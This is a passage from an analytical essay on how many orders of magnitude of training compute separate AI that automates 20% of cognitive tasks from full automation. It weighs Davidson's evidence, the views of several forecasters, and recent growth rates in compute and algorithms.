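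Davidson's other brain comparison is between people. He concludes from studies of brain volume and intelligence that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points, and he assumes that a 10% larger AI model would gain as much. A tenfold increase in size takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points. He thinks the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155 would be enough to go from doing less than 20% of tasks to doing nearly all of them. Training compute rises with the square of model size, so a model ten times as large needs 100 times the compute, a gap of two orders of magnitude.

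Other assumptions make the gap smaller still. People with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, so a brain ten times as large would do only ten times as much computing in a lifetime, and the gap would be one order of magnitude. Using an IQ range of 70 to 125 would also halve the number of orders of magnitude, and making both changes leaves half an order, or a factor of about three.

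This calculation extrapolates far beyond its data, which cover ordinary variation between people, whose brains differ in size by far less than a factor of ten. Davidson himself describes the extrapolation as heroic. The calculation also assumes that larger brains cause higher IQ scores and that the relationship holds for neural networks, which are trained in a completely different way.

The reviewer also questions the assumption that larger brains get more training data. Comparisons across species give it some support, because animals with more neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, take longer to develop. A kitten searches for a hidden object at about two weeks old and a human baby at about eight months. But the human cortex has about 65 times as many neurons as a cat's and takes only about 17 times as long to develop, so development time rises more slowly than the number of neurons.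 The reviewer knows of no such evidence within a species. Without the assumption, the IQ comparison gives one order of magnitude instead of two, as in Davidson's own alternative.

A more basic objection is that AI has different strengths from a primate brain. Davidson gives the example of a pocket calculator, which can multiply two seven-digit numbers when someone with an IQ of 45 can't do it in their head. Chimpanzee and human brains work in very similar ways, so we should expect a growing primate brain to catch up with people at nearly everything at about the same time, perhaps while its size doubles. AI will probably become useful in many fields long before it can match people in all of them, which makes the gap larger than the brain comparison suggests.

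The reviewer explains this with a chart. One axis shows the lowest IQ at which a person can do a task, and the other shows how difficult the task is for machines compared with people. The IQ calculation covers only the first axis, but automating all work depends on both, because a task that almost anyone can do may still be extremely hard for a machine. So the brain figures give a minimum for the gap, which may be much larger.

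The rebuttal isn't conclusive. A system that was far better than people in enough fields might find ways around its weaknesses, just as humans can't outrun a cheetah but can build a car, and then its worst tasks wouldn't delay full automation for long. Davidson still accepts the rebuttal's basic point and raises his estimates. His IQ calculation gives about one order of magnitude after he considers the alternatives, but his best guess is two to three.

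### Jobs that AI can only partly do

Another argument for a small gap is that it is hard to automate only part of a job. Giving a presentation, for example, involves learning about the subject, planning the talk, writing it, checking it for errors and delivering it. An AI that could write the slides from a well-organised plan would be of limited use if preparing the plan in the right format took as long as writing the slides. Automating one step may save little time until AI can also do the steps before and after it.

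Davidson illustrates this with an imaginary economy that has 100 basic tasks. Every job uses 90 of them, so jobs share most of their tasks, and a firm can't start automating a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. AI learns the basic tasks one at a time in random order. On average, a job reaches the threshold when AI can do about 89 of the 100 tasks. For most of this time, AI improves steadily but has almost no effect on the economy. Then it starts automating nearly every job at once, and finishes soon afterward.

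If those 100 tasks were spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude of training compute, all of the visible automation would happen during roughly the last order of magnitude. The argument shortens the gap by placing its start later.

Davidson cites as evidence a 2018 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could do at least some of the tasks in most occupations, but all of them in only a few. To benefit from it, firms would usually have to redesign the jobs. Such obstacles matter more because Davidson's definition of "readily" allows firms only a year to adapt. Firms could automate many more parts of jobs if they had several decades to reorganise, but he expects developers to cross even a large gap in less than twenty years.

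It is unclear how much this reduces the gap, and Davidson doesn't give a figure. He invented the thresholds in his imaginary economy, and a lower one would allow automation to begin much earlier. Firms can also change a job to suit the AI, for example by keeping every plan in a format it can read.

The reviewer also argues that a delay in using AI isn't the same as a smaller compute gap. A smaller gap reduces the extra compute developers need to go from partial to full automation, while a delay occurs because firms need time to reorganise, however much compute developers have. Both can shorten the period between AI's first large effect and full automation, but they may lead to very different paths, and the reviewer would prefer to model the delays separately.

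### How Davidson arrives at four

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Estimated gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Upper limit only | 5 |
| Limits of existing AI | Lowers the upper limit | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2 |
| Differences between domains | About 5; more than 3, and 8 is plausible | 4 |
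| Progress within one domain | About 5; more than 4 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | About 3; 1 is plausible | 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3; 0.5 is plausible | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller | 4 |

His overall figure of four comes partly from a weighted average of an adjusted version of this table. He doesn't reproduce the calculation there, but it is easy to approximate. With horizon length set to 5 and human brain size to 2.5, the five rows with numbers average 4.2. The difficulty of automating part of a job then lowers the estimate slightly.

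The average depends more on the brain comparisons than on the within-domain evidence. Removing the within-domain evidence, as the reviewer would like, lowers it only from 4.2 to 4.0. Removing both brain comparisons raises it to 5, and keeping only the brain comparisons lowers it to 2.7. Someone who thinks brains are a poor guide to AI should therefore expect a gap of at least five orders of magnitude on Davidson's own evidence, before any reduction for partly automated jobs.

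The reviewer objects to averaging the estimates. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least four, then it is at least four, and an average of three would contradict the stronger argument. The reviewer would instead take roughly the highest lower bound, and finds the one from Finnveden's language tests especially convincing. The comments seem to refer to an earlier draft, whose table gave about four orders for differences between domains. If the estimates are lower bounds, four is close to the smallest plausible gap, and the reviewer suspects that Davidson has underestimated the gap.

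This is a serious criticism, though part of it no longer applies to the published table. Davidson's central estimates for brains already include an increase for AI's uneven strengths, so they aren't simply minimums. Taking the highest lower bound also isn't always safer, because each bound is a rough guess and the highest of several rough guesses is likely to be too high. The highest bound in the table, more than five orders of magnitude, comes from horizon length, which is among the arguments Davidson trusts least. Even so, AI's uneven strengths call for an increase in nearly every row, and he had no way to measure how large it should be.

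Davidson defends the middle of his range by arguing that the alternatives are less plausible. In his summary, he argues that a gap below two orders of magnitude fits poorly with how gradually AI has improved as training runs grew, and with the likelihood that AI will be much better at some tasks than others. A gap much above five orders of magnitude seems hard to reconcile with how quickly ability appears to rise with brain size in humans and chimpanzees. The upper end of his range depends heavily on these brain comparisons.

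Davidson's simulations use a slightly smaller gap than his best guess. He ran the Full Takeoff Model 10,000 times with different values for the gap, the compute needed for full automation and other quantities. Some combinations were inconsistent with what AI could do at the time. For example, a large gap combined with a low requirement for full automation would mean that AI could already do a noticeable share of all work. Davidson redrew the values whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development, which reduced the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The reduction depends on a judgement about the AI of the early 2020s, so it adds no new evidence about how much tasks differ.

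### From GPT-4 to an AI engineer

In the debate that Habryka moderated, Kokotajlo and Cotra discussed a more concrete gap, between GPT-4 and an AI that could do the job of a remote OpenAI engineer while thinking at ten times human speed. Kokotajlo doubted that the two were four orders of magnitude of training compute, or ten years, apart. GPT-4 was already good at writing code, and he thought speeding up AI research with such a system was well within reach.

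Cotra thought four orders of magnitude was roughly right. She pointed out that this was less than two generations of GPT models, so the engineer would arrive before a GPT-6. Davidson had made a similar comparison when he guessed that two jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would take AI from doing 20% of language tasks to doing all of them. Cotra was cautious mainly because, since 2020, she had repeatedly expected impressive lab results to become valuable products sooner than they did.

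Cotra also thought that language models were still poor at learning new things on the spot. GPT-3 could translate a sentence into French after seeing a few examples, but it already knew both languages, and the examples only showed it which task to do. People can do much more than this, since brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah can also design rockets and run companies. She expected developers to work around the weakness, but thought they would need larger models or more engineering.

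Kokotajlo thought the slow arrival of products showed instead how long it takes to turn a model into something people will buy, and that the models were more capable than their sales suggested. He said that even if AI progress stopped immediately, people would build enough applications for AI to produce far more economic value in 2030 than in 2023. He first suggested several orders of magnitude more, then accepted that two might be the upper limit. Another participant answered that going from $1 billion a year to $100 billion is easier than going from $100 billion to $10 trillion, and that doubling the speed of AI research was more like the second step. Kokotajlo replied that it depended on when it happened, and that there were still many easy improvements to make.

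Cotra's agreement with the number four doesn't support Davidson's estimate, because the distance she discussed runs from GPT-4, far below his 20% mark, to a single demanding job. Her answer implies faster progress than his best guess. GPT-4 took no more compute than the largest training run at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI put at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four orders of magnitude above that is 5 × 10²⁹, or about 10³¹ after a generous allowance for better algorithms since 2020. Davidson's best guess is that AI would need 10³² FLOP to do even 20% of cognitive tasks. Both could be right if engineering is one of the easier kinds of work for AI. Otherwise, full automation probably takes less than 10³⁶ FLOP, which would make a large gap less likely.

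## Why might the gap be about ten orders of magnitude?

Several of Davidson's arguments set a minimum for the gap, so a figure above four orders of magnitude is easy to defend. It is harder to find anyone whose best guess is ten. Ten comes up in several discussions, but people measure the gap from different starting points, and most offer the number as a limit or an illustration.

### Who says ten?

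The ten-order figure appears most plainly in the reader's comment on Barnett's essay. Barnett had linked to a forecast of the compute needed for AI that transforms the economy, which peaked at about 10³⁵ FLOP, ten orders of magnitude above the roughly 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4. The reader thought this was far too high and preferred four orders. Barnett replied that it wasn't his view either, and that he regarded the forecast as an upper bound. His own estimate centred on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, about seven orders above GPT-4, with a standard deviation of about three orders. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve, his estimate implies roughly a one-in-six chance that the gap is ten orders or more.

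Four other sources give figures close to ten orders of magnitude. Scott Alexander's 2023 summary of Davidson's work on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, gives a range with nine at the top. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* raises the possibility of more than eight. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *How Close Are We to AGI*, Erdil mentions rates of automation that would put the total between five and ten. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, the Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Erdil and Besiroglu, Patel draws out an argument from history that implies about nine.

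| Who | Orders of magnitude | From | To | Offered as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of Barnett's essay | 10 | GPT-4 | AI that transforms the economy | A reading of a forecast that Barnett didn't share |
| Alexander | 9 | AI able to do 20% of jobs | All jobs | Upper limit |
| The reviewer | More than 8 | Easiest useful task | Hardest useful task | A possibility, with a condition |
| Erdil | 5 to 10 | First task automated | All tasks | An illustration |
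| Besiroglu | About 9 | Models of early 2025 | All remote work | Implied by his figures; he gives no total |

None of these is a best guess for the gap in training compute between AI that can automate 20% of tasks and AI that can automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, but he calls the size of the gap very uncertain in his summary, hosted by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

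According to Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude is about one jump of that size, and a gap of ten orders is about two and a half. This comparison counts only physical compute. Algorithms also improved between the two models, so the jump in effective compute was larger, and a ten-order gap in effective compute would equal fewer than two and a half such jumps.

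### Subtracting today's AI from full automation

Alexander puts GPT-4 at about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the reader's figure, and human-level AI at 10³⁵, the median in Bio Anchors. GPT-4 could do very few jobs and human-level AI can by definition do all of them, so AI able to do 20% must lie somewhere between. The two figures are eleven orders of magnitude apart, or twelve with Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶, and Alexander uses twelve. AI seemed far from doing 20% of jobs, and a thousandfold increase in compute was the least that might conceivably get it there, so he subtracts three orders of magnitude and gets a gap of nine.

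Since the smallest plausible deduction is three orders of magnitude, the largest plausible gap for that requirement is nine. Davidson's stricter lower limits for the 20% mark reduce that maximum to eight or 7.5. Alexander describes Davidson's estimate as a range from one to nine, with the most weight near four.

Starting from GPT-4 would bring the figure above ten, but GPT-4 had barely affected the economy. A later comment on the debate that Habryka moderated puts OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $4 billion, less than a ten-thousandth of what people earn worldwide. Revenue understates the value that users get from AI, but that value would have had to be over a hundred times OpenAI's revenue to reach the 1% mark, let alone 20%.

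The gap could also reach ten orders of magnitude if full automation took more than 10³⁶ FLOP. Davidson concluded from market values that doing 20% of cognitive tasks would take more than 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and ten orders of magnitude above that is 3 × 10³⁸. *GATE* lets users set the requirement for full automation, and Erdil told the Future of Life Institute that it could plausibly be as high as about 10⁴⁰, though not much higher. He bases this ceiling on the computation that evolution used, as Bio Anchors did, though he acknowledges that evolution had the advantage of hundreds of millions of years.

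This ceiling is based on our own history, which may have been unusually lucky, because only a species that has become intelligent can ask how much computation its evolution took. Erdil says he first overlooked this problem. In the debate that Habryka moderated, Erdil says he later corrected for it and found that it made little difference, but he still took the episode as a reason not to trust his own reasoning too much.

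A ten-order gap from the 20% mark is therefore possible, but only if the requirement for full automation is near the top of the plausible range and the 20% mark is near the bottom. The two are unlikely to occur together, because if the hardest work takes far more compute than Davidson expects, moderately hard work probably does too. He pairs a requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP with a gap of six orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% mark at 10³³ FLOP.

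The requirement may also be much lower than 10³⁶ FLOP. Kokotajlo said in the same debate that his own estimate was a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's, partly because he had lost faith in comparisons with the brain. He said someone who took those comparisons seriously might insist on a model with 100 trillion parameters, but he no longer did. If Davidson's lower alternative of 10³¹ FLOP is right, the requirement is only about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the largest training run of 2022, and the gap from 20% must be smaller than that. Erdil, by contrast, doubted that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough for AI to replace people at most or all tasks. But that doubt is consistent with a requirement anywhere from just above 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP, so it is weak evidence about whether the gap is four orders of magnitude or ten.

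Erdil has another reason to think the gap may be large. Researchers measure algorithmic progress mostly on vision and language tests, where algorithms improve about threefold a year. Erdil points out that this rate can't have held for long, because over 35 years it would compound to almost seventeen orders of magnitude. Matching the brain with 1990 algorithms would then have taken far more computation than evolution used.

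One explanation is that fast progress began only with deep learning, in about 2012. Another is that the tests are too narrow and overstate general progress, as Barnett warned. Erdil says this would have the same effect as raising the training requirement. On the Epoch AI podcast, Besiroglu attributes about half of recent progress to training compute and the other half to better algorithms and data. If only half of the gains from algorithms and data carry over to work in general, a gap that is really 7.5 orders of magnitude would look like ten on the usual measure.

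### How many tasks does each order of magnitude automate?

Erdil explains the idea behind Davidson's model and *GATE* this way: once AI starts to automate work, each order of magnitude of effective compute might automate another 10% or 20% of the economy's tasks. Going from no automation to full automation would take five orders of magnitude at 20% per order, or ten at 10%.

This is weak support for ten orders of magnitude, because Erdil was describing how such a model works, not estimating the rate. The count also starts from 0%. Starting from Davidson's 20% mark leaves eight orders of magnitude with the shallower slope and four, Davidson's best guess, with the steeper one.

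The shallow slope can be checked against Davidson's other evidence. If full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP and each order of magnitude automates 10% of tasks, AI starts to take over work at 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the compute of the largest training run at the start of 2025, and can do 20% of tasks at 10²⁸. Davidson thought that reaching 20% would probably take more than 10²⁸ FLOP, and more than 3 × 10²⁸ judging by market values. If full automation takes 10³⁷ FLOP instead, AI reaches 20% at 10²⁹ and the conflict disappears. A gap of ten orders of magnitude between zero and full automation is therefore compatible with his evidence, but AI would have to become useful almost as early as that evidence allows.

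A constant slope is doubtful. In the market estimates that Davidson collected, the value of AI doubled about once for each order of magnitude of training compute. If that pattern held, AI would need a little over four orders of magnitude to go from 1% of tasks to 20%, and only 2.3 more to reach 100%. The first order of magnitude would add one percentage point, and the last would add about fifty. Extending the early slope in a straight line would therefore greatly overestimate the gap.

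However, the pattern may not hold all the way to full automation. Value can double easily while AI does little of the world's work, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. The curve would then be steep in the middle and shallow at the top, as in Korinek and Suh's scenario with a long tail of complex tasks. In that case, a few easy early successes would be very weak evidence of how far away full automation is.

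### Adding one kind of difficulty to another

In Davidson's evidence, easy and hard language tests are about four orders of magnitude apart in compute, and AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft by reinforcement learning, used over four orders more compute than a language model of similar size. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* points out that these differences could add up. If tasks that require reinforcement learning vary in difficulty as much as language tasks do, and each one also needs over four extra orders of compute, more than eight orders separate the easiest language task from the hardest reinforcement-learning task.

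The reviewer adds that all of these tasks must matter to the economy, and some may not. Very few people earn a living from StarCraft, for example. The sum applies only if some valuable work is as hard as the hardest language task and also needs the kind of training that uses the most compute.

The reviewer also starts counting from the easiest useful task, earlier than Davidson's 20% mark. If tasks are spread evenly over eight orders of magnitude, 6.4 of those orders lie above that mark. But an even spread is unlikely if the two difficulties are unrelated, because few tasks will be extremely hard in both ways. Suppose tasks vary evenly over four orders according to subject, and separately over four orders according to how much reinforcement learning they need. Most tasks then fall near the middle of the total range, and AI can do 20% of them after about 2.5 orders, 80% after about 5.5, and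 all of them after eight. The gap from 20% to 100% is therefore about 5.5 orders, closer to Davidson's four than to ten.

The penalty for reinforcement learning is the less certain of the two numbers, because it comes from comparing AlphaStar with GPT-1, a language model that was much less skilled. AlphaStar could beat nearly all human players, while GPT-1 wrote far worse than any professional. Part of the difference in compute therefore comes from the difference in skill rather than the method of learning.

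AlphaStar also had to learn everything from StarCraft. Developers can now start with a language model trained on a large part of the internet, then add reinforcement learning. In the 2025 interview, Patel says that this second stage used only a small fraction of the total compute in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. That is far less than a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. However, these models practised largely on maths and programming, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. Work that takes months to show results may take much more compute to learn by trial and error.

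The reviewer doesn't expect AI to go through eight orders of magnitude of training compute before full automation. Shortly before the review, researchers had found that language models do better when they write out a chain of thought. The reviewer saw this as a change in kind, like a person switching from snap judgement to deliberate thinking, and wouldn't have been shocked if another such trick had led to full automation within a few years. Measures of algorithmic efficiency don't capture such advances well. If no such trick appears and a model like Davidson's is right, the reviewer expects a slower transition than Davidson does, because Davidson may have underestimated the gap.

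### Skills that evolution has already optimised

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks most people find easy, such as picking up a cup, have tended to be harder for computers than tasks most people find hard, such as proving a theorem. The usual explanation is that evolution improved movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years, but there was no selection pressure for mathematical ability.

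In their podcast, Erdil and Barnett argue that we overlook the most important skills because almost everyone has them. Mathematicians earn a tiny share of the world's wages. Far more work depends on carrying out simple tasks competently and changing a plan when circumstances change. Erdil says that even if science relies on mathematics, it also relies on hundreds of other things, and automating one of them would still leave the others as bottlenecks.

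Erdil suggests that variation between people is a clue to which skills will be hardest for AI. If nearly everyone performs a task about equally well, evolution has probably optimised people for it, and a machine will have trouble matching even an average person. Chess ability, by contrast, varies widely. Taking computers from the level of a medium club player (1200 Elo) to that of a world champion (2800 Elo) required about five orders of magnitude of extra computing power and better software. Yet people's brains differ little in size or energy use, so the club player must be using theirs very inefficiently, which suggests that evolution didn't prepare it for chess.

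Barnett finds no such spread in how well people hold a fork, write with a pencil or assemble furniture. Some people are quicker or more practised, but most adults can do these things. By Erdil's reasoning, the human brain already does them efficiently, so AI can't outperform people by exploiting a human weakness, as it did at chess.

This reasoning predicts which tasks AI will master last, but not how many more orders of magnitude of training compute they will take. The chess figure can't show that a heavily optimised skill takes at least five orders more than club-level chess, and Erdil doesn't claim that it does. Classic chess programs searched through possible moves instead of learning from data, so most of the extra compute went into playing, not training. AlphaGo did learn, and on Davidson's figures it would have needed only one to three orders more training compute to go from intermediate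 amateur to the best in the world at Go.

The figures in Erdil's essay for Epoch AI span a wider range. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the work of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. The advantage shrinks by more than eight orders of magnitude from arithmetic to research. But these figures measure the speed of finished systems rather than the compute needed to train them, and a pocket calculator needs no training.

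The step from translation to research is more relevant because both involve trained models. It covers at least two orders of magnitude. If model size explained all of that difference, training compute would differ by at least four orders, because it rises with the square of model size, but size probably doesn't explain all of it. Erdil notes that AI agents produce a lot of written reasoning for each action, which slows down a model of any size.

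Erdil's pessimism comes mainly from how unevenly AI had improved by early 2025. Within about five years, models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in the world at programming contests. He saw much slower progress in long-term planning and common sense. Anthropic's model Claude took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in Pokémon Red, although it could have given a human player decent advice on how to leave. Barnett had similar trouble with OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, which kept looking at the same content because it couldn't find its way to the next page.

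Erdil accepts that his rule about variation has exceptions, and vision is a big one. Evolution has optimised eyesight for a very long time, and most people see well. Yet computer vision became impressive about when Moravec had predicted, once computers were about as powerful as the relevant part of the brain, so AI didn't need many extra orders of magnitude of compute to learn the skill. Conversation looks like another exception. Almost everyone can converse, yet language models learned to do it before they became good at hard mathematics.

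AI had plenty of training data for vision and conversation because the internet is full of pictures and text. The internet has far less about what a hand feels as it tightens a screw, or how a good manager notices that a project is going wrong. Erdil tells Patel that many human skills lack good training data, and his essay names real-world data as one of the main limits on AI progress. If data is the constraint, ten billion times as much compute might still not be enough for these tasks, but the right recordings might make them possible with little more compute than before. Common human skills could then be the last that AI masters even if the compute gap isn't large. Physical skills also matter more for GATE's gap than for Davidson's, because GATE's includes manual work.

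### What did the last ten orders of magnitude achieve?

Besiroglu estimates how much more compute AI needs from how much its past advances took. He tells Patel that the compute used in the largest training runs grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude between AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the deep learning boom, and the models of early 2025. Over that period, AI gained perhaps three major abilities. It mastered complex games such as Go and Dota between 2015 and 2020, then learned to use language fluently, then became good at abstract reasoning, maths and coding. Besiroglu puts the rate at about one new ability for every three orders of magnitude of compute.

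Besiroglu thinks that AI may need several more abilities to do all remote work, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and other media as fully as a person does. If each of these three took three orders of magnitude more training compute, together they would take nine. Besiroglu doesn't do this sum, but it fits his conclusion that AI might need far more compute than the world can soon provide. He expects compute to grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power supplies and chip factories take up a sizable share of world output.

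The total depends heavily on how one counts the abilities. Staying coherent over a long task and acting independently could be a single ability, which would reduce the total to six orders of magnitude, while two further abilities that nobody has thought of yet would raise it to fifteen. Dividing past growth in compute by the number of abilities also gives the pace at which they arrived, not how much compute each one required. Training runs grew because chips became cheaper and companies spent more. The compute that DeepMind used to master Go did not contribute to later language models, so the abilities were not successive stages of a single process.

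Patel objects that the most recent abilities took very little extra compute. By his account, turning a language model into a competent chatbot took about 1% more, and teaching models to reason took a similarly small share. An increase of 1% is about 0.004 orders of magnitude, compared with the three orders that Besiroglu's average would suggest. Patel cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who calls such improvements "unhobblings". In this view, models already have much of the intelligence they need but lack experience of ordinary working life, such as a firm's emails and internal messages. If models can learn to act independently with similarly little extra compute, most of the nine orders would be unnecessary.

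Besiroglu replies that the final step seems to require few resources only because of everything that came before it. Someone who wanted to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips and an internet-sized collection of text to give the model enough knowledge. They would also have had to make it produce long chains of reasoning at a useful speed. He expects the ability to act independently to look simple in hindsight too, after years of work on what makes it possible.

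Patel and Erdil give compatible accounts of the past, but they disagree about whether current models are already a good enough base for the remaining abilities. Patel thinks a language model gives developers something to build on that nobody had in 2015. Erdil answers that people could have said the same about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games without studying human play. Researchers tried to apply it to mathematics and other fields, but it didn't work very well. He also thinks reasoning was always likely to come early, because many of AI's milestones since 1950, including chess, involved complex reasoning.

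Patel and Erdil disagree in the same way about how jobs break down into tasks. Patel suggests that computer work consists of small tasks like booking a flight, so AI that can do those should soon be able to do the rest. Erdil compares this to saying that everything people do is just moving parts of their bodies. Each movement is simple, but combining them is hard. He adds that even travel agents spend only a small part of their time making bookings.

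The size of the gap depends mostly on transfer, meaning how well AI can apply what it learned from one task to a different one. If transfer is poor, developers have to train each ability separately, and the compute adds up. If it is good, one method could produce many abilities at once, and the gap could be small even though the tasks look very different to us. In the 2023 debate that Habryka moderated, Cotra proposed training an AI on many kinds of video game but no first-person shooters, then testing whether it could play a shooter decently after about an hour of practice. Cotra's forecast put the automation of remote jobs 13 years away and Erdil's put it 40 years away, but Erdil said that seeing this result in 2025 would move his forecast substantially towards hers.

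Cotra leaned slightly against such strong transfer arriving within a decade, but thought developers could speed up AI research without it. She compared the likely result to a grizzly bear's instinct for catching salmon. Training could give AI an equally strong instinct for coding, even if the AI remained much worse than people at picking up an unrelated skill. That might be enough to automate AI research. To automate all work this way, developers would have to train AI for every trade. The gap would approach ten orders of magnitude only if the hardest trades needed vastly more compute, and not just different data.

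## How long would ten orders of magnitude take at recent rates of progress?

If effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate, it will increase by ten orders of magnitude in about seven to nine years and by four in about three, even if AI doesn't speed up its own development. But roughly half of that growth comes from larger training runs, which will run into limits on money, chips and power. After that, most of the growth would have to come from better algorithms, and ten orders of magnitude could take from under ten years to more than twenty.

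### How fast is each part growing?

Effective compute grows because developers spend more on training, each dollar buys more computation, and better algorithms need fewer operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a regularly updated set of statistics, covers the first two. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the estimate for compute, although the figures cover different periods.

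Some of the extra money pays for longer training runs rather than more chips. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost by 1.4 leaves about 2.5-fold annual growth in the value of the chips a run uses at one time.

The 49% figure comes from Epoch AI's estimates of the chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which is also an improvement of about 49% a year. These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, but the speeds developers get in practice also depend on software, memory and networking.

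Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale of ability. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which rises with the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability to training compute with the formula

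C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), since each family used a single training method. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same improvement from compute alone would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much of it.

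The plausible range runs from onefold, meaning no progress, to fiftyfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Llama implies that algorithms improve fivefold a year, Llama 2 fourfold, and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, their central figure would be closer to the threefold rate that earlier studies found.

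Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models fell five- to tenfold a year. This is consistent with fast progress but doesn't establish how fast it is, because it measures the price of running a model rather than training one, and that price also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins.

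### From growth rates to years

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the time to cross a gap is

years = gap in orders of magnitude / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold, or about 1.48 orders of magnitude. At that rate, ten orders of magnitude take about 6.8 years.

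| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from | Four orders | Ten orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Starting rate in Davidson's 2023 model | 10 years | 25 years |
| 5-fold | Physical compute alone | 5.7 years | 14 years |
| 12-fold | Physical compute 4-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 3.7 years | 9.3 years |
| 30-fold | Physical compute 5-fold, algorithms 6-fold | 2.7 years | 6.8 years |

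The time required depends about as much on the growth rate as on the size of the gap. Ten orders of magnitude at the fastest rate in the table take less time than four at the slowest. Ho and colleagues' full range for algorithmic progress, combined with fivefold annual growth in physical compute, gives 4.2 to 14 years for ten orders and 1.7 to 5.7 years for four.

Each count begins at the start of the gap, so the 2.7 years for Davidson's four orders of magnitude would run from the 20% mark, not from today.

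### How large can training runs get?

Developers can't keep making their training runs longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier developers will reach this length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. In a 2025 episode of Epoch AI's podcast, its head of data, Yafah Edelman, explained that a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms and may finish just as soon. A long run also delays turning the model into a product. She thought three to six months was a reasonable length.

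Edelman estimated that without longer runs, training compute would grow only 2.5- to threefold a year. Dividing fivefold growth by 1.4, the yearly growth in run length that Epoch AI measured, gives a milder slowdown, to about 3.6-fold. Edelman said companies could keep up fivefold growth for a couple of years by devoting whole data centres to training, but she didn't expect them to do so. Companies often train on only part of a data centre. xAI, for example, trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000.

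The leading developers have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have added compute faster than the world as a whole and may hold a much larger share within a few years. After that, their growth would depend on how quickly the chip industry expands. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

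Higher spending can't make up the difference for long. Spending on AI data centres and equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year. If it grew 3.5-fold annually, as training costs have, it would exceed today's world output within four years. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Erdil said he expected growth in training runs to slow in about 2030 for this reason, unless AI had expanded the economy enough by then to pay for more. Epoch AI likewise thinks recent trends could continue until 2030, which leaves little more than three years of growth at the present pace.

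More money also doesn't immediately produce more chips. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, rather than production of the processors themselves. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Erdil pointed out that paying twice as much for a power plant may not get it built much sooner.

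In the 2023 debate that Habryka moderated, Kokotajlo and Cotra both expected this problem. They thought developers could increase training compute quickly for a few years by buying chips that the industry could already make. After that, the industry would have to expand faster, which money alone probably couldn't achieve. Kokotajlo thought AI would more likely than not transform the world before this easy growth ran out, while Cotra thought it would more likely do so afterward.

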